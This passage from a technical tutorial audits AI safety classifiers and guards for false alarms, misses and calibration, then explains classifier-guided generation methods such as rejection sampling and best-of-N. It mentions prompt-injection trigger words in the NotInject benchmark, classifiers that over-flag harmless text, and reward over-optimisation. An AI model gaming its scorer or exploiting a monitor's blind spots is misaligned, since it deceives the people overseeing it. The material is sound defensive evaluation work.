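The operator should count a pair as correct only if the classifier gets both texts right. Otherwise, a classifier that blocks everything would score 50% on the first three kinds of pair.

*HateCheck* applied this idea on a large scale. Röttger and colleagues drew 59 candidate tests from earlier research and their interviews, and kept 29. Of these, 18 contain hate and 11 contain harmless text that closely resembles it. Most of the 3,728 cases come from templates, so the same sentence appears with the names of seven different groups. Five annotators checked every case and agreed almost perfectly, partly because the researchers had left out contested matters such as humour.

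In December 2020 and January 2021, they tested Perspective and a commercial competitor, SiftNinja, along with the two BERT models. For Perspective, they used the "identity attack" attribute with a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the percentage of cases that each classifier got right. The BERT column gives results for the model that did better on cases about disabled people.

| Test | Right answer | Perspective | BERT | SiftNinja |
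|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with profanity | Hateful | 100.0 | 82.9 | 1.4 |
| Harmless profanity | Not hateful | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Implicit derogation | Hateful | 85.0 | 71.4 | 0.0 |
| Neutral identity mention | Not hateful | 84.1 | 20.6 | 100.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 28.4 | 39.5 | 18.5 |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | Not hateful | 15.6 | 26.6 | 79.8 |
| Negated hate | Not hateful | 3.8 | 12.8 | 96.2 |

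Perspective clearly did more than match words against a list, since it distinguished hateful from harmless swearing and caught most implicit derogation. It failed when a sentence reversed the meaning of a usually hateful phrase, as in "No Muslim deserves to die." SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate because it classed nearly everything as harmless, and it caught only 9% of the hateful cases.

These results apply only to the attribute tested. According to a guide from Discourse, which makes forum software, Perspective's standard toxicity model flags "I f*****g love you man" at the default settings, but its severe-toxicity model doesn't. Röttger and colleagues also point out that passing a test shows only the absence of one particular weakness. A classifier that correctly classifies every negation in the suite may still fail on a new one.

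### Current safety classifiers and alarming words

Newer classifiers make fewer of these mistakes. Many are "guards", language models trained to flag unsafe prompts and answers. XSTest, a later suite led by Röttger, is a standard test that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A guard called Arbiter wrongly flagged only 4.8% of these harmless prompts, according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026).

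Alarming words still affect classifiers, especially when a prompt contains several. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to override a model's instructions. The Granite guard flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of prompts with three. For Qwen3Guard, the figure rose from zero to 3.5%. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) describes false alarms on harmless uses of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down". It also attributes many apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong benchmark labels, so an operator should read the failures as well as count them.

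A direct test is to keep the alarming words and change the rest of the prompt. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that a classifier without training for the task rated prompts with sensitive keywords above 0.88 for risk, even when the wording clearly marked them as enquiries. The guard built for the task scored harmless enquiries at 0.003 and attacks at 0.992. On a separate set of 238 harmless prompts, the first classifier wrongly flagged 35.7% and the guard 0.4%. The test prompts came from the domain the guard was built for, so its advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

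A low false-alarm rate can also mean that a guard rarely flags anything. ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, had no false alarms at all on NotInject. But when Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested it on a balanced set of harmful and harmless items from several benchmarks, it missed 50.2% of the harmful ones. *Safety-Flag* combines seven benchmarks with about 200 items each and poses every item as the same yes-or-no question. Hu compared four guards with six general-purpose models and found large differences:

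| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

A classifier can flag harmless text or pass harmful text. Llama-3.1-8B flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents, and OLMo-2-7B passed "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. GPT-4.1 mini was also included for reference. All of these models are now old, but both kinds of error are easy to recognise.

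A single summary score can hide differences in the kinds of errors classifiers make. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) present a guard developed by their chip start-up. Its F1 score is within one point of the strongest open guard's, but it flags fewer than half as many harmless prompts. An operator should ask for the false alarm and miss rates separately.

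### Machine-written text

Most toxicity classifiers are trained on comments written by people, but steering methods apply them to text from a language model. When Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgements, agreement was 8 percentage points lower on GPT-2's outputs than on web texts. With 100 texts in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The correlation was also lower, by too much to attribute to chance alone, but part of that drop could reflect a difference in the texts, since correlations tend to be lower when scores cover a narrower range.

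An operator needs about 325 texts in each group to detect a gap of this size reliably. The machine-written texts should come from the model that the classifier will steer, using prompts like those of real users, because a classifier's mistakes on GPT-2's rambling web prose poorly predict its mistakes on a modern chatbot's output.

A classifier may score only the beginning of a long text, so length needs a separate test. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, according to research cited by Hartmann and colleagues, and its published documentation doesn't mention this. That is enough for the short continuations in *RealToxicityPrompts*, but it covers only about the first 80 words of a chatbot's answer. A simple way to find such a limit is to put the same insult at the beginning, middle and end of separate copies of a long harmless text and compare the scores.

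### Languages and dialects

A classifier that works well in standard American English may fail elsewhere. In one test in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021), Perspective gave "Motherfucker, let it go!" a toxicity score of 0.97. The same English sentence with an equivalent Hindi swearword scored 0.10. Perspective also erred in the other direction, scoring "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" at 0.17.

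These pairs test words the researchers already suspected. To find others, Ghosh and colleagues searched 73 million tweets from seven countries for words that were unusually common in tweets Perspective scored as toxic. They then substituted each word for "person" in 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person". Ordinary insults raised every template to a high score. Words like "muslim" and "feminist" had their largest effect on templates with middling scores, which suggests that the classifier treats them as weak evidence of toxicity.

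Local raters then judged how offensive the words were. Raters in India found the group that included "muslim" and "hindu" no more offensive than words that barely affected the score. Raters in Nigeria did find the corresponding group more offensive. Someone who doesn't know local usage could therefore mistake a correct score for bias, or the reverse.

A classifier can also respond to the language a text is written in. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to score German tweets about vaccines, then machine-translated the tweets into English and scored them again. The median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012, and on average, moderation based on Perspective would have removed about four times as many tweets in German as in English. Softer wording in translation is an unlikely explanation, because the scores of Italian tweets hardly changed under the same procedure.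 German letters such as "ä" didn't explain the difference either, because German tweets without them had similar scores. An operator who uses one threshold for every language will therefore filter some languages much more heavily than others.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) provides ready-made tests in ten languages. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent of the English examples, so native speakers have to add cases for their own language. Dialects also need tests from their speakers, who can write or collect a few hundred acceptable texts. The operator can then check whether the classifier blocks a larger share of these than of similar texts in the standard language. General benchmarks often don't show this difference. *Safety-Flag*, for example, covers only English and doesn't break down its results by dialect.

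### What a score of 0.7 means

After these tests, the operator has to choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier rejects a text. This would be easiest if the score were calibrated, so that 70% of texts with a score of 0.7 were toxic. But a score can be calibrated for one collection of texts and badly wrong for another, because the probability that a text with a given score is toxic also depends on how common toxic text is in the collection.

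Suppose a score is calibrated on a collection that is half toxic. In that collection, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, so such a score is 7/3 times as common among toxic texts as among non-toxic ones. Now suppose that only 2% of a model's outputs are toxic, so that the odds before scoring are 2 to 98. The new odds are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.048$$

and the probability of toxicity is $0.048/1.048$, or about 4.5%. More than 95% of the outputs with that score would be acceptable. For an output to be more likely toxic than not, its score would have to exceed 0.98. The calculation assumes that toxic texts get the same range of scores in both collections, and likewise for non-toxic texts. If the model's toxic outputs are milder than the toxic comments in the original collection, the assumption fails.

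Researchers disagree about whether Perspective's scores are calibrated. Gehman and colleagues treat them as probabilities because Jigsaw adjusted them with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated because Jigsaw normalised them against a set that was half toxic. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a score can be calibrated on a balanced set and still be far too high for ordinary text. But Hartmann and colleagues also write that the score doesn't correspond to agreement among annotators, which contradicts documentation quoted on GitHub that a score of 0.8 means 8 out of 10 readers would find the text toxic. Jigsaw hasn't published its full method, so outsiders can't settle the question.

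They can measure calibration on their own texts, though. Vidgen and colleagues did this with tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British election, taking 50 tweets from each 0.05 interval on Perspective's scale. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only 0.2 that most annotators would call the tweet toxic. If the base rate alone explained this gap, about 10% of the tweets would have been toxic.

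They then fitted a curve that converts Perspective's scores into probabilities. On tweets set aside for testing, this reduced the average squared error (the Brier score) from 0.25 to 0.06. Answering 0.5 for every tweet would give an error of 0.25. Perspective already ranked tweets well before the correction, scoring a randomly chosen toxic tweet above a non-toxic one about 90% of the time. Because the curve always rises, it left this ranking unchanged. The correction therefore helps an operator choose a threshold but can't make the classifier better at telling abuse from harmless text.

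Language models that act as classifiers tend to be overconfident, but temperature scaling, a simpler correction, often works for them. It divides the log-odds of the score by a constant $T$, which the operator fits on labelled examples. Hu found that the best values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. With $T = 9$, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.62. The correction reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But Hu fitted $T$ on a set of items about half of which were harmful, so the operator would still have to adjust the results for the real base rate.

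### Choosing the threshold

With a calibrated probability, the right threshold depends on the cost of each error. If letting a toxic text through is $\lambda$ times as bad as blocking an acceptable one, the operator should block a text when its probability of toxicity $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

For $\lambda = 10$, this threshold is about 9%. If 2% of outputs are toxic and the score comes from a balanced set, a probability of 9% corresponds to a score of about 0.83.

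Hu uses the same idea to compare whole classifiers. If a share $\pi$ of the texts is harmful, the average cost per text is

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

where FA is the false-alarm rate and Miss is the share of harmful texts that get through. When at most 5% of texts were harmful and both errors cost the same, OLMo-2-7B was the cheapest of the six general-purpose models, despite missing more than half of the harmful items. At 5%, its cost works out at 0.12. But passing every text without any classifier would cost only 0.05. If a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, passing everything costs 0.50, OLMo-2-7B costs 0.36 and Qwen2.5-32B costs 0.22.

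A filter for rare violations is therefore worth having only if misses are much worse than false alarms, or if false alarms are very rare. False alarms would probably be less common in real use than in these tests, since some of the harmless test items were chosen to look alarming. An operator can also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, whereas Hu's comparison uses each model's plain yes-or-no answer. The final choice should be based on labelled outputs from the operator's own system that were not used for calibration.

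### Classifiers that read a written policy

The definition of toxicity in Perspective or Detoxify comes from its training labels, and changing it requires new labels and new training. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma instead take a written policy as part of their input. The operator supplies the policy and the text to be judged, and the guard answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". For a numerical score, the operator can compare the logits of the two answers:

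$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

An operator can therefore add a line such as "Quoting an insult in order to criticise it is allowed" and retest the quotation pairs a minute later. With a fixed-label classifier, the same change could require thousands of new examples. But fixed-label classifiers are usually smaller and need less compute, which matters when a steering method has to score every candidate token.

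A guard may not follow its written policy closely. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that language models given specific written criteria sometimes applied broad notions of what is unsafe instead. An advertiser who writes a permissive policy could therefore still lose placements next to harmless content. Minimal pairs can detect this if the operator runs them under two policies that require opposite answers, such as one that allows swearing and one that forbids it. If the scores hardly change between policies, the guard is applying its own definition instead of the policy's.

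The guards' training also limits what they can detect. Hu attributes many of ShieldGemma's misses to its policy, which covers only four types of harm. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items. All four guards in the comparison had fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average. Guards also have different default categories, so two of them can classify the same text differently. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy and give heavy weight to privacy and intellectual property, while Qwen3Guard often flags politically sensitive topics.

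Small changes to the prompt can also reverse a model's tendency to flag too much or too little. Hu tested four general-purpose models on three benchmarks. Rewording the instructions preserved the tendency in 11 of 12 cases, but swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in four cases. The policy and the prompt around it are in effect part of the classifier, so an operator should store them with a version number and repeat the audit after every change.

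Each new version of the guard also needs a new audit. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports one set of harmless examples on which Llama Guard 1 flagged nothing, Llama Guard 2 flagged everything, and the smallest Llama Guard 3 flagged 62.5%. Meta has since released Llama Guard 4, which also handles images, and Hu's figures for version 3 may not apply to it. ShieldGemma 2 classifies only images, so steering text with ShieldGemma still requires the original version.

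## Selecting among finished outputs with a classifier

Once an operator has a classifier and a threshold, the simplest way to steer the model is to let it write complete texts and use the classifier's scores to choose among them.

### The distribution to aim for

The operator wants the text that the model would have written anyway, except that the constraint must hold. In terms of probability, this is the model's distribution conditional on the event $A$ that the text satisfies the constraint. The definition of conditional probability gives

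$$p(y \mid x, A) = \frac{p(y, A \mid x)}{p(A \mid x)} = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\phi(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,\phi(y')}$$

The second step treats the verifier's score $\phi(y)$ as the probability that $y$ satisfies the constraint, as Ahmed and colleagues do. The denominator, called $Z$ below, is the probability that a text drawn from the model satisfies the constraint.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what it thought of a speech, and the model can give only three replies. The probabilities and scores are invented.

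| Reply | Model $p$ | Score $\phi$ | $p \times \phi$ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've met houseplants with more to say." | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| "A bit long, but I liked the ending." | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| "What a wonderful speech!" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The products add up to $Z = 0.40$, and dividing each by 0.40 gives the target. The insult still has a 15% probability because the verifier gives it a 10% chance of being acceptable. To exclude it, the operator can apply a threshold of 0.5 and replace each score with 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). The target then becomes 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

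Under a pass/fail rule, the criticism remains three times as likely as the praise, just as in the original model. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that keeping such ratios preserves the knowledge reflected in the model's probabilities. If the original model makes a sentence saying potatoes come from South America 100 times as likely as one saying they come from Africa, and both sentences pass, the ratio stays at 100.

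They also prove that no other distribution that always obeys the rule is as close to the original model. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares a steered distribution $q$ with the original $p$:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is zero if the two are identical. For the pass/fail target, it equals $-\ln Z$, which is 0.9 nats in the example and 4.6 nats if only 1% of the model's outputs pass.

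### Why nobody can compute it exactly

The sum in the denominator is easy to compute with three replies, but for a real model, the verifier would have to score every possible text, which is intractable even for short outputs.

Kim and colleagues prove that, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP, it is impossible in general to train a model whose ordinary next-token distribution matches the target. Their proof uses texts that consist of a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, with a rule that passes only correct solutions. Checking a solution is quick. But a model that matched the target would write only solvable puzzles, so one could use its probabilities to tell whether any given puzzle has a solution. No fast program can do that if the conjecture is true. The proof doesn't show that politeness is this hard, but Kim and colleagues know of no exact method even for a rule as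 simple as avoiding the word "bad".

### Rejection sampling

It is much easier to draw samples from the target than to calculate its probabilities. Rejection sampling does this in three steps:

1. Draw a complete text from the model.
2. Score it with the verifier.
3. Return the text if it passes the threshold. Otherwise, discard it and start again.

The program can instead sample from the score-weighted target in the table by accepting each text with probability $\phi(y)$, so a text with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being accepted.

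The result is exact. A single attempt produces and accepts the text $y$ with probability $p(y)\phi(y)$, and it ends in a rejection with probability $1-Z$. Adding up the chances that $y$ is accepted on the first attempt, the second, and so on gives

$$p(y)\phi(y)\left[1 + (1-Z) + (1-Z)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{p(y)\phi(y)}{Z}$$

which is the target distribution.

This method discards all the text the classifier rejects. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes that the expected number of draws is $1/Z$, where $Z$ is the probability of accepting a draw. An unlucky run can take much longer. For a 95% chance of accepting at least one draw, the number of draws $n$ must satisfy $1-(1-Z)^n \ge 0.95$.

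| Share of outputs that pass | Average draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

Estimating the number of draws per reply from the average pass rate across prompts can be misleading. Suppose 90% of outputs pass on half of the prompts and 1% pass on the other half. A reply then takes 51 draws on average, because the hard prompts use up nearly all the draws, while an estimate from the overall pass rate of about 45% would be roughly two. An operator therefore needs a limit on attempts and a fallback reply for when they run out. With a limit of 10, the fallback would appear on 90% of the hard prompts.

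Selection also guarantees only that the classifier accepted the text, and false acceptances become a serious problem when the desired property is rare. Suppose 1% of outputs have the property, and the classifier passes 95% of those and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 outputs, it passes 95 that have the property and 198 that don't. About two thirds of the accepted texts therefore break the constraint, and drawing more outputs doesn't change that proportion.

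When a prefix is enough to prove that a text breaks a rule, a sampler can avoid repeating the failure. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) stores every prefix proved invalid and removes its probability from later draws, which saves computation and still samples from the exact target distribution. This helps most when a few tokens can prove a violation, as with a syntax error. A classifier that scores only finished texts can't rule out a prefix, because the same prefix might pass with a different ending.

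### Best-of-N

Rejection sampling draws until a text passes, whereas best-of-N draws a fixed number of texts and returns the one with the highest score. The cost is always $N$ generations, and because no draw depends on another, a server with enough capacity can run them at the same time. But the output comes from a different distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive it exactly. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a draw from the model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two texts have the same score, best-of-N returns $y$ with probability

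$$q_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

The first term is the probability that all $N$ draws score at most as high as $y$. Subtracting the second removes the cases where they all score lower. For the three replies about the speech, the methods give:

| Reply | Model | Pass/fail target | Score-weighted target | Best-of-2 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Mild criticism | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
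| Praise | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

With two draws, the insult still appears more than a third of the time, because both draws are often insults and best-of-N has to return one of them. With ten, the insult almost disappears, but so does much of the criticism, which was acceptable. As $N$ grows, the chatbot ends up praising every speech. An operator who only wants to prevent abuse should therefore use rejection sampling, or choose at random among the candidates that pass. Best-of-N makes more sense if a higher score means a better text.

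Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If the praise had scored 0.81 instead of 1.0, the last two columns would be the same. Calibration therefore doesn't affect best-of-N, whereas rejection sampling with a fixed threshold depends on it. But best-of-N also treats a lead of 0.001 like a lead of 0.5, so if several candidates score above 0.99, the choice between them may be close to arbitrary.

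A variant called soft best-of-N does use the size of the gaps. As Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe it, the program draws $N$ texts and then picks text $i$ at random with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

where $r_i$ is the text's score. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is purely random, and for very large $\lambda$ the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. If $r_i$ is the logarithm of the verifier's score and $\lambda = 1$, each candidate's chance is proportional to $\phi$, and the output approaches the score-weighted target as $N$ grows. Khalaf and colleagues recommend the softer choice mainly as a defence against over-optimisation, since a large $N$ increasingly favours texts that the classifier overrates.

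### How far best-of-N moves from the model

There is a standard formula for the divergence between best-of-N and the original model. Rank all possible texts by score, and let $u$ be the share of the model's outputs that a text matches or beats. For a single draw, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ draws, it has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

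This comes to 0.2 nats for $N = 2$, 1.4 for $N = 10$ and 3.6 for $N = 100$. A pass/fail rule that a quarter of outputs satisfy moves the distribution about as much as $N = 10$.

Many researchers had treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-N can at most always return the better one, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. In the speech example, the true divergence of best-of-10 is 1.24 nats. The formula is nearly exact when every text is very improbable, which is usually the case for long outputs and moderate $N$.

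The density $Nu^{N-1}$ is never greater than $N$, so best-of-N can't make any text more than $N$ times as likely as it was. A piece of gibberish that the model writes once in a million times will appear at most once in 100,000 with best-of-10, however high the classifier scores it. This limit explains why best-of-N rarely ruins a model's fluency. Beirami and colleagues likewise describe a small divergence as a sign that the model has largely kept its capabilities.

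But the bound doesn't guarantee that the selected text is good. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are sarcastic compliments, and the classifier scores them as warmer than everything else. Best-of-10 will return one 40% of the time, with a divergence well within the bound. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more extreme result about models trained with a penalty on KL divergence. If large overestimates are common enough (the errors are "heavy-tailed"), some of these models can reach arbitrarily high scores without being any more useful than the original. The reward models they measured seemed to have lighter tails, so this may not be a problem in practice yet.

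### When selection is enough

Selection works well if most outputs already satisfy the constraint. If 98% of a chatbot's replies pass, rejecting the rest and trying again adds only 2% to the number of generations. A modest $N$ can make a large difference even when violations are more common. In the toxicity experiment of Ahmed and colleagues, best-of-N reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 37% to 3%, according to the same classifier that selected the outputs. Selection may be the only option if a company offers its model through an interface that returns only finished text. It also suits work that nobody is waiting for, such as writing product descriptions overnight.

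Selecting among finished outputs fails most clearly when the desired property is rare. Kim and colleagues gave a small model the gloomy opening of a story and required a last sentence that a sentiment classifier scored above 0.98 for joy. Only 1 in 200 continuations passed, so a 95% chance of getting at least one that passes would take about 600 draws. For still rarer properties, even measuring the pass rate takes many samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, say that a reliable estimate takes around a million samples if the event has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Their method uses less compute. It pauses generation at intervals and makes extra copies of unfinished texts that look promising, then gives the copies less weight so that the estimate stays unbiased.

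Long texts are more likely to be rejected because a single bad sentence can make the whole output fail. Suppose each sentence has an independent 5% chance of breaking the constraint. A text of 40 sentences then passes only 13% of the time, and a program that rejects whole texts has to generate 311 sentences on average to get 40 good ones. If it could check each sentence as it was written and regenerate only the failures, it would need about 42.

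The third problem arises when text appears on screen while the model is still writing. A 600-token reply takes 12 seconds to generate at 50 tokens per second. If a classifier needs the complete reply, as most deployed guards do according to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), the operator must either show nothing for those 12 seconds or show unchecked text. Best-of-N can't show anything early either, because the winner is unknown until every candidate is complete.

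A compromise is to hold back one sentence at a time. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard that checks each sentence while the model writes the next one, so the reader notices little delay after the first sentence. Across five benchmarks, it caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. Guards built for complete replies can do much worse on partial ones, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. On the paper's own benchmark, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of safe replies at some point. Holding back single sentences also loses some of the benefit of selection, because the program can't replace a sentence the user has already read.

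### Getting by with fewer draws

The easiest way to raise the pass rate is to ask for the property in the prompt and then filter the results. The filter still enforces the rule, but prompting changes the text in other ways. When Kim and colleagues prompted a model to use the word "amazing", it tended to put the word near the beginning, and its texts were less varied than those from plain rejection sampling. In the story task, prompted continuations turned cheerful too abruptly. Training the model towards the target distribution worked better. It raised the share of acceptable endings from 0.5% to 30.6% and kept the outputs close to that distribution, but the model must be retrained for each new constraint.

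Another approach is to stop drawing once a text is good enough. With a pass/fail rule, this is simply rejection sampling. With a graded score, the question is whether another draw is likely to improve on the best text so far by enough to justify its cost. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as the "Pandora's box" problem from economics, in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and may keep only the best. If each draw costs $c$ and has a random value $v$, the best policy is to stop at the first value of at least $\tau$, where

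$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v-\tau,\,0)\big] = c$$

At this threshold, the expected gain from another draw equals the penalty for making it. Suppose a text's value is the share of the model's outputs that it beats. The expected gain is then $(1-\tau)^2/2$, so a penalty of 0.005 per draw gives $\tau = 0.9$. The program stops at the first text in the top 10%, which takes 10 draws on average and gives an average value of 0.95. Best-of-N has an average value of $N/(N+1)$, so it would need 19 draws to match this.

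In practice, the distribution of scores for a new prompt isn't known in advance, so the program has to estimate it while generating replies. Kalayci and colleagues fit a curve to the upper half of the scores seen so far and set the threshold on the high side to avoid stopping too early. They tested the method on 200 prompts with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, which score how much people would like a reply. For all but the lowest quality targets, the method matched best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer generations, with the largest savings at the strictest targets.

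Drawing one text at a time is slow, however, when a server could have produced them all at once. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, therefore allow only two batches. After the first, the program estimates how much a second batch of $N$ texts would improve on the best one so far. If that text beats a share $u$ of the model's outputs, the expected improvement is

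$$\frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}$$

The expected improvement from a second batch of 10 is 0.038 at $u = 0.9$ but only 0.0005 at $u = 0.99$. The program draws the second batch if the improvement is worth the extra generations and waiting time. It predicts the waiting time from how long the first batch took.

The two-batch method saves fewer generations than the method of Kalayci and colleagues. When delay didn't matter, it matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer generations, or 25% fewer if it was given the true distribution of scores. When each second of delay counted as much as 10 generations and batch size had no effect on speed, the reduction fell to 0.5%. It reached 28% when delay counted ten times as much and batch time grew in proportion to batch size. These results come from simulations with artificial delays, so real servers may behave differently. But an operator who can run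 40 draws in parallel, and whose users are waiting, probably has little to gain over plain best-of-40.

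## Steering each token with a score for unfinished text

Selecting among finished outputs wastes the computation used to generate every text the classifier rejects. A decoder can avoid much of this waste by estimating, before it writes each token, how likely the finished text is to satisfy the constraint.

### The token-level rule

The goal is still the conditional target distribution, but the decoder now has to sample from it one token at a time. Let $A$ again be the event that the finished text satisfies the constraint. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a candidate token $v$ on the condition that $A$ will happen:

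$$p(v \mid y_{<t}, x, A) = \frac{p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)\; P(A \mid y_{<t}, v, x)}{P(A \mid y_{<t}, x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate. A token's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times the chance that the finished text will satisfy the constraint if the model writes that token next.

Take a chatbot that has to be polite and has written "Your speech was". The numbers are invented.

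| Next token | Old probability | Chance of success | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| "long" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| "lovely" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The products add up to 0.42, the chance that the unsteered model would finish this sentence politely. "Dull" stays possible because the sentence could still continue "in places, but I liked the ending".

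If the chances of success are exact, following this rule at every step produces exactly the target distribution. Each step's denominator cancels the previous step's chance of success, and only the first and last terms remain:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\frac{P(A \mid y_{\le t}, x)}{P(A \mid y_{<t}, x)} = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\phi(y)}{Z}$$

The token-level rule also corrects the distortion caused by masking banned tokens. In the earlier example, masking left "full of" and "tired" at 50% each, although "full of" led to a banned word 90% of the time. The rule multiplies the probability of "full of" by 0.1 and that of "tired" by 1. After renormalization, "full of" has the correct probability of 9%.

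The chance of success is an average over all possible continuations, which is intractable to compute exactly. The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### Why a classifier for complete texts misjudges prefixes

An ordinary classifier can score the prefix plus each candidate token, but it scores the text as if it ended there. One example in *Predict, Don't React* is the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, so a detector of explicit violations may pass it, although the likely continuations are harmful. A classifier can also make the opposite error and flag "I hate" as hostile, when the full sentence may be "I hate to leave so early".

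A classifier's scores for prefixes may not even be meaningful. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, examine reward models trained on pairs of complete answers. If people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the loss for that pair is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. No prefix appears in this loss, so training can drive it to its minimum whatever scores the model gives to prefixes. In the extreme case, the model scores every prefix as 0 and reveals its judgement only at the last token. Steering with such a model would leave all the other tokens unchanged.

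The theorem describes what training permits, but a real network will probably generalise somewhat from complete texts to nearly complete ones. Still, *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng et al., 2025) describes a practical version of the problem, in which moderation tools trained on complete outputs tend to stop harmful text late because they judge better as more of the response appears.

The remedy is to train on unfinished text. Rashid and colleagues cut both answers in each pair to the same length and treat the beginning of the preferred answer as the better prefix. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that the first answer will turn out better than the second. Li and colleagues instead built a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses with a label for every word. The labels are crude, because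 a language model marked the harmful sentences and every noun, verb and adjective in them counted as harmful. A monitor trained on this data reached a macro F1 above 0.95 after reading, on average, only the first 18% of a response. The monitor also reads the prompt, which helps a lot on this dataset. Based on the dataset's counts, calling a response harmful whenever its prompt was harmful would already score about 0.78.

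Researchers also disagree somewhat about what a prefix's score should mean. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a prefix by its best possible continuation instead of its average one. If 99% of the continuations are insults that score 0 and 1% are compliments that score 1, the average is 0.01 and the best is 1. The best-case score makes sense for a decoder that can reliably find the compliment, but the average is right for a decoder that samples, since most of its samples would be insults.

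### FUDGE: predicting the outcome from the prefix

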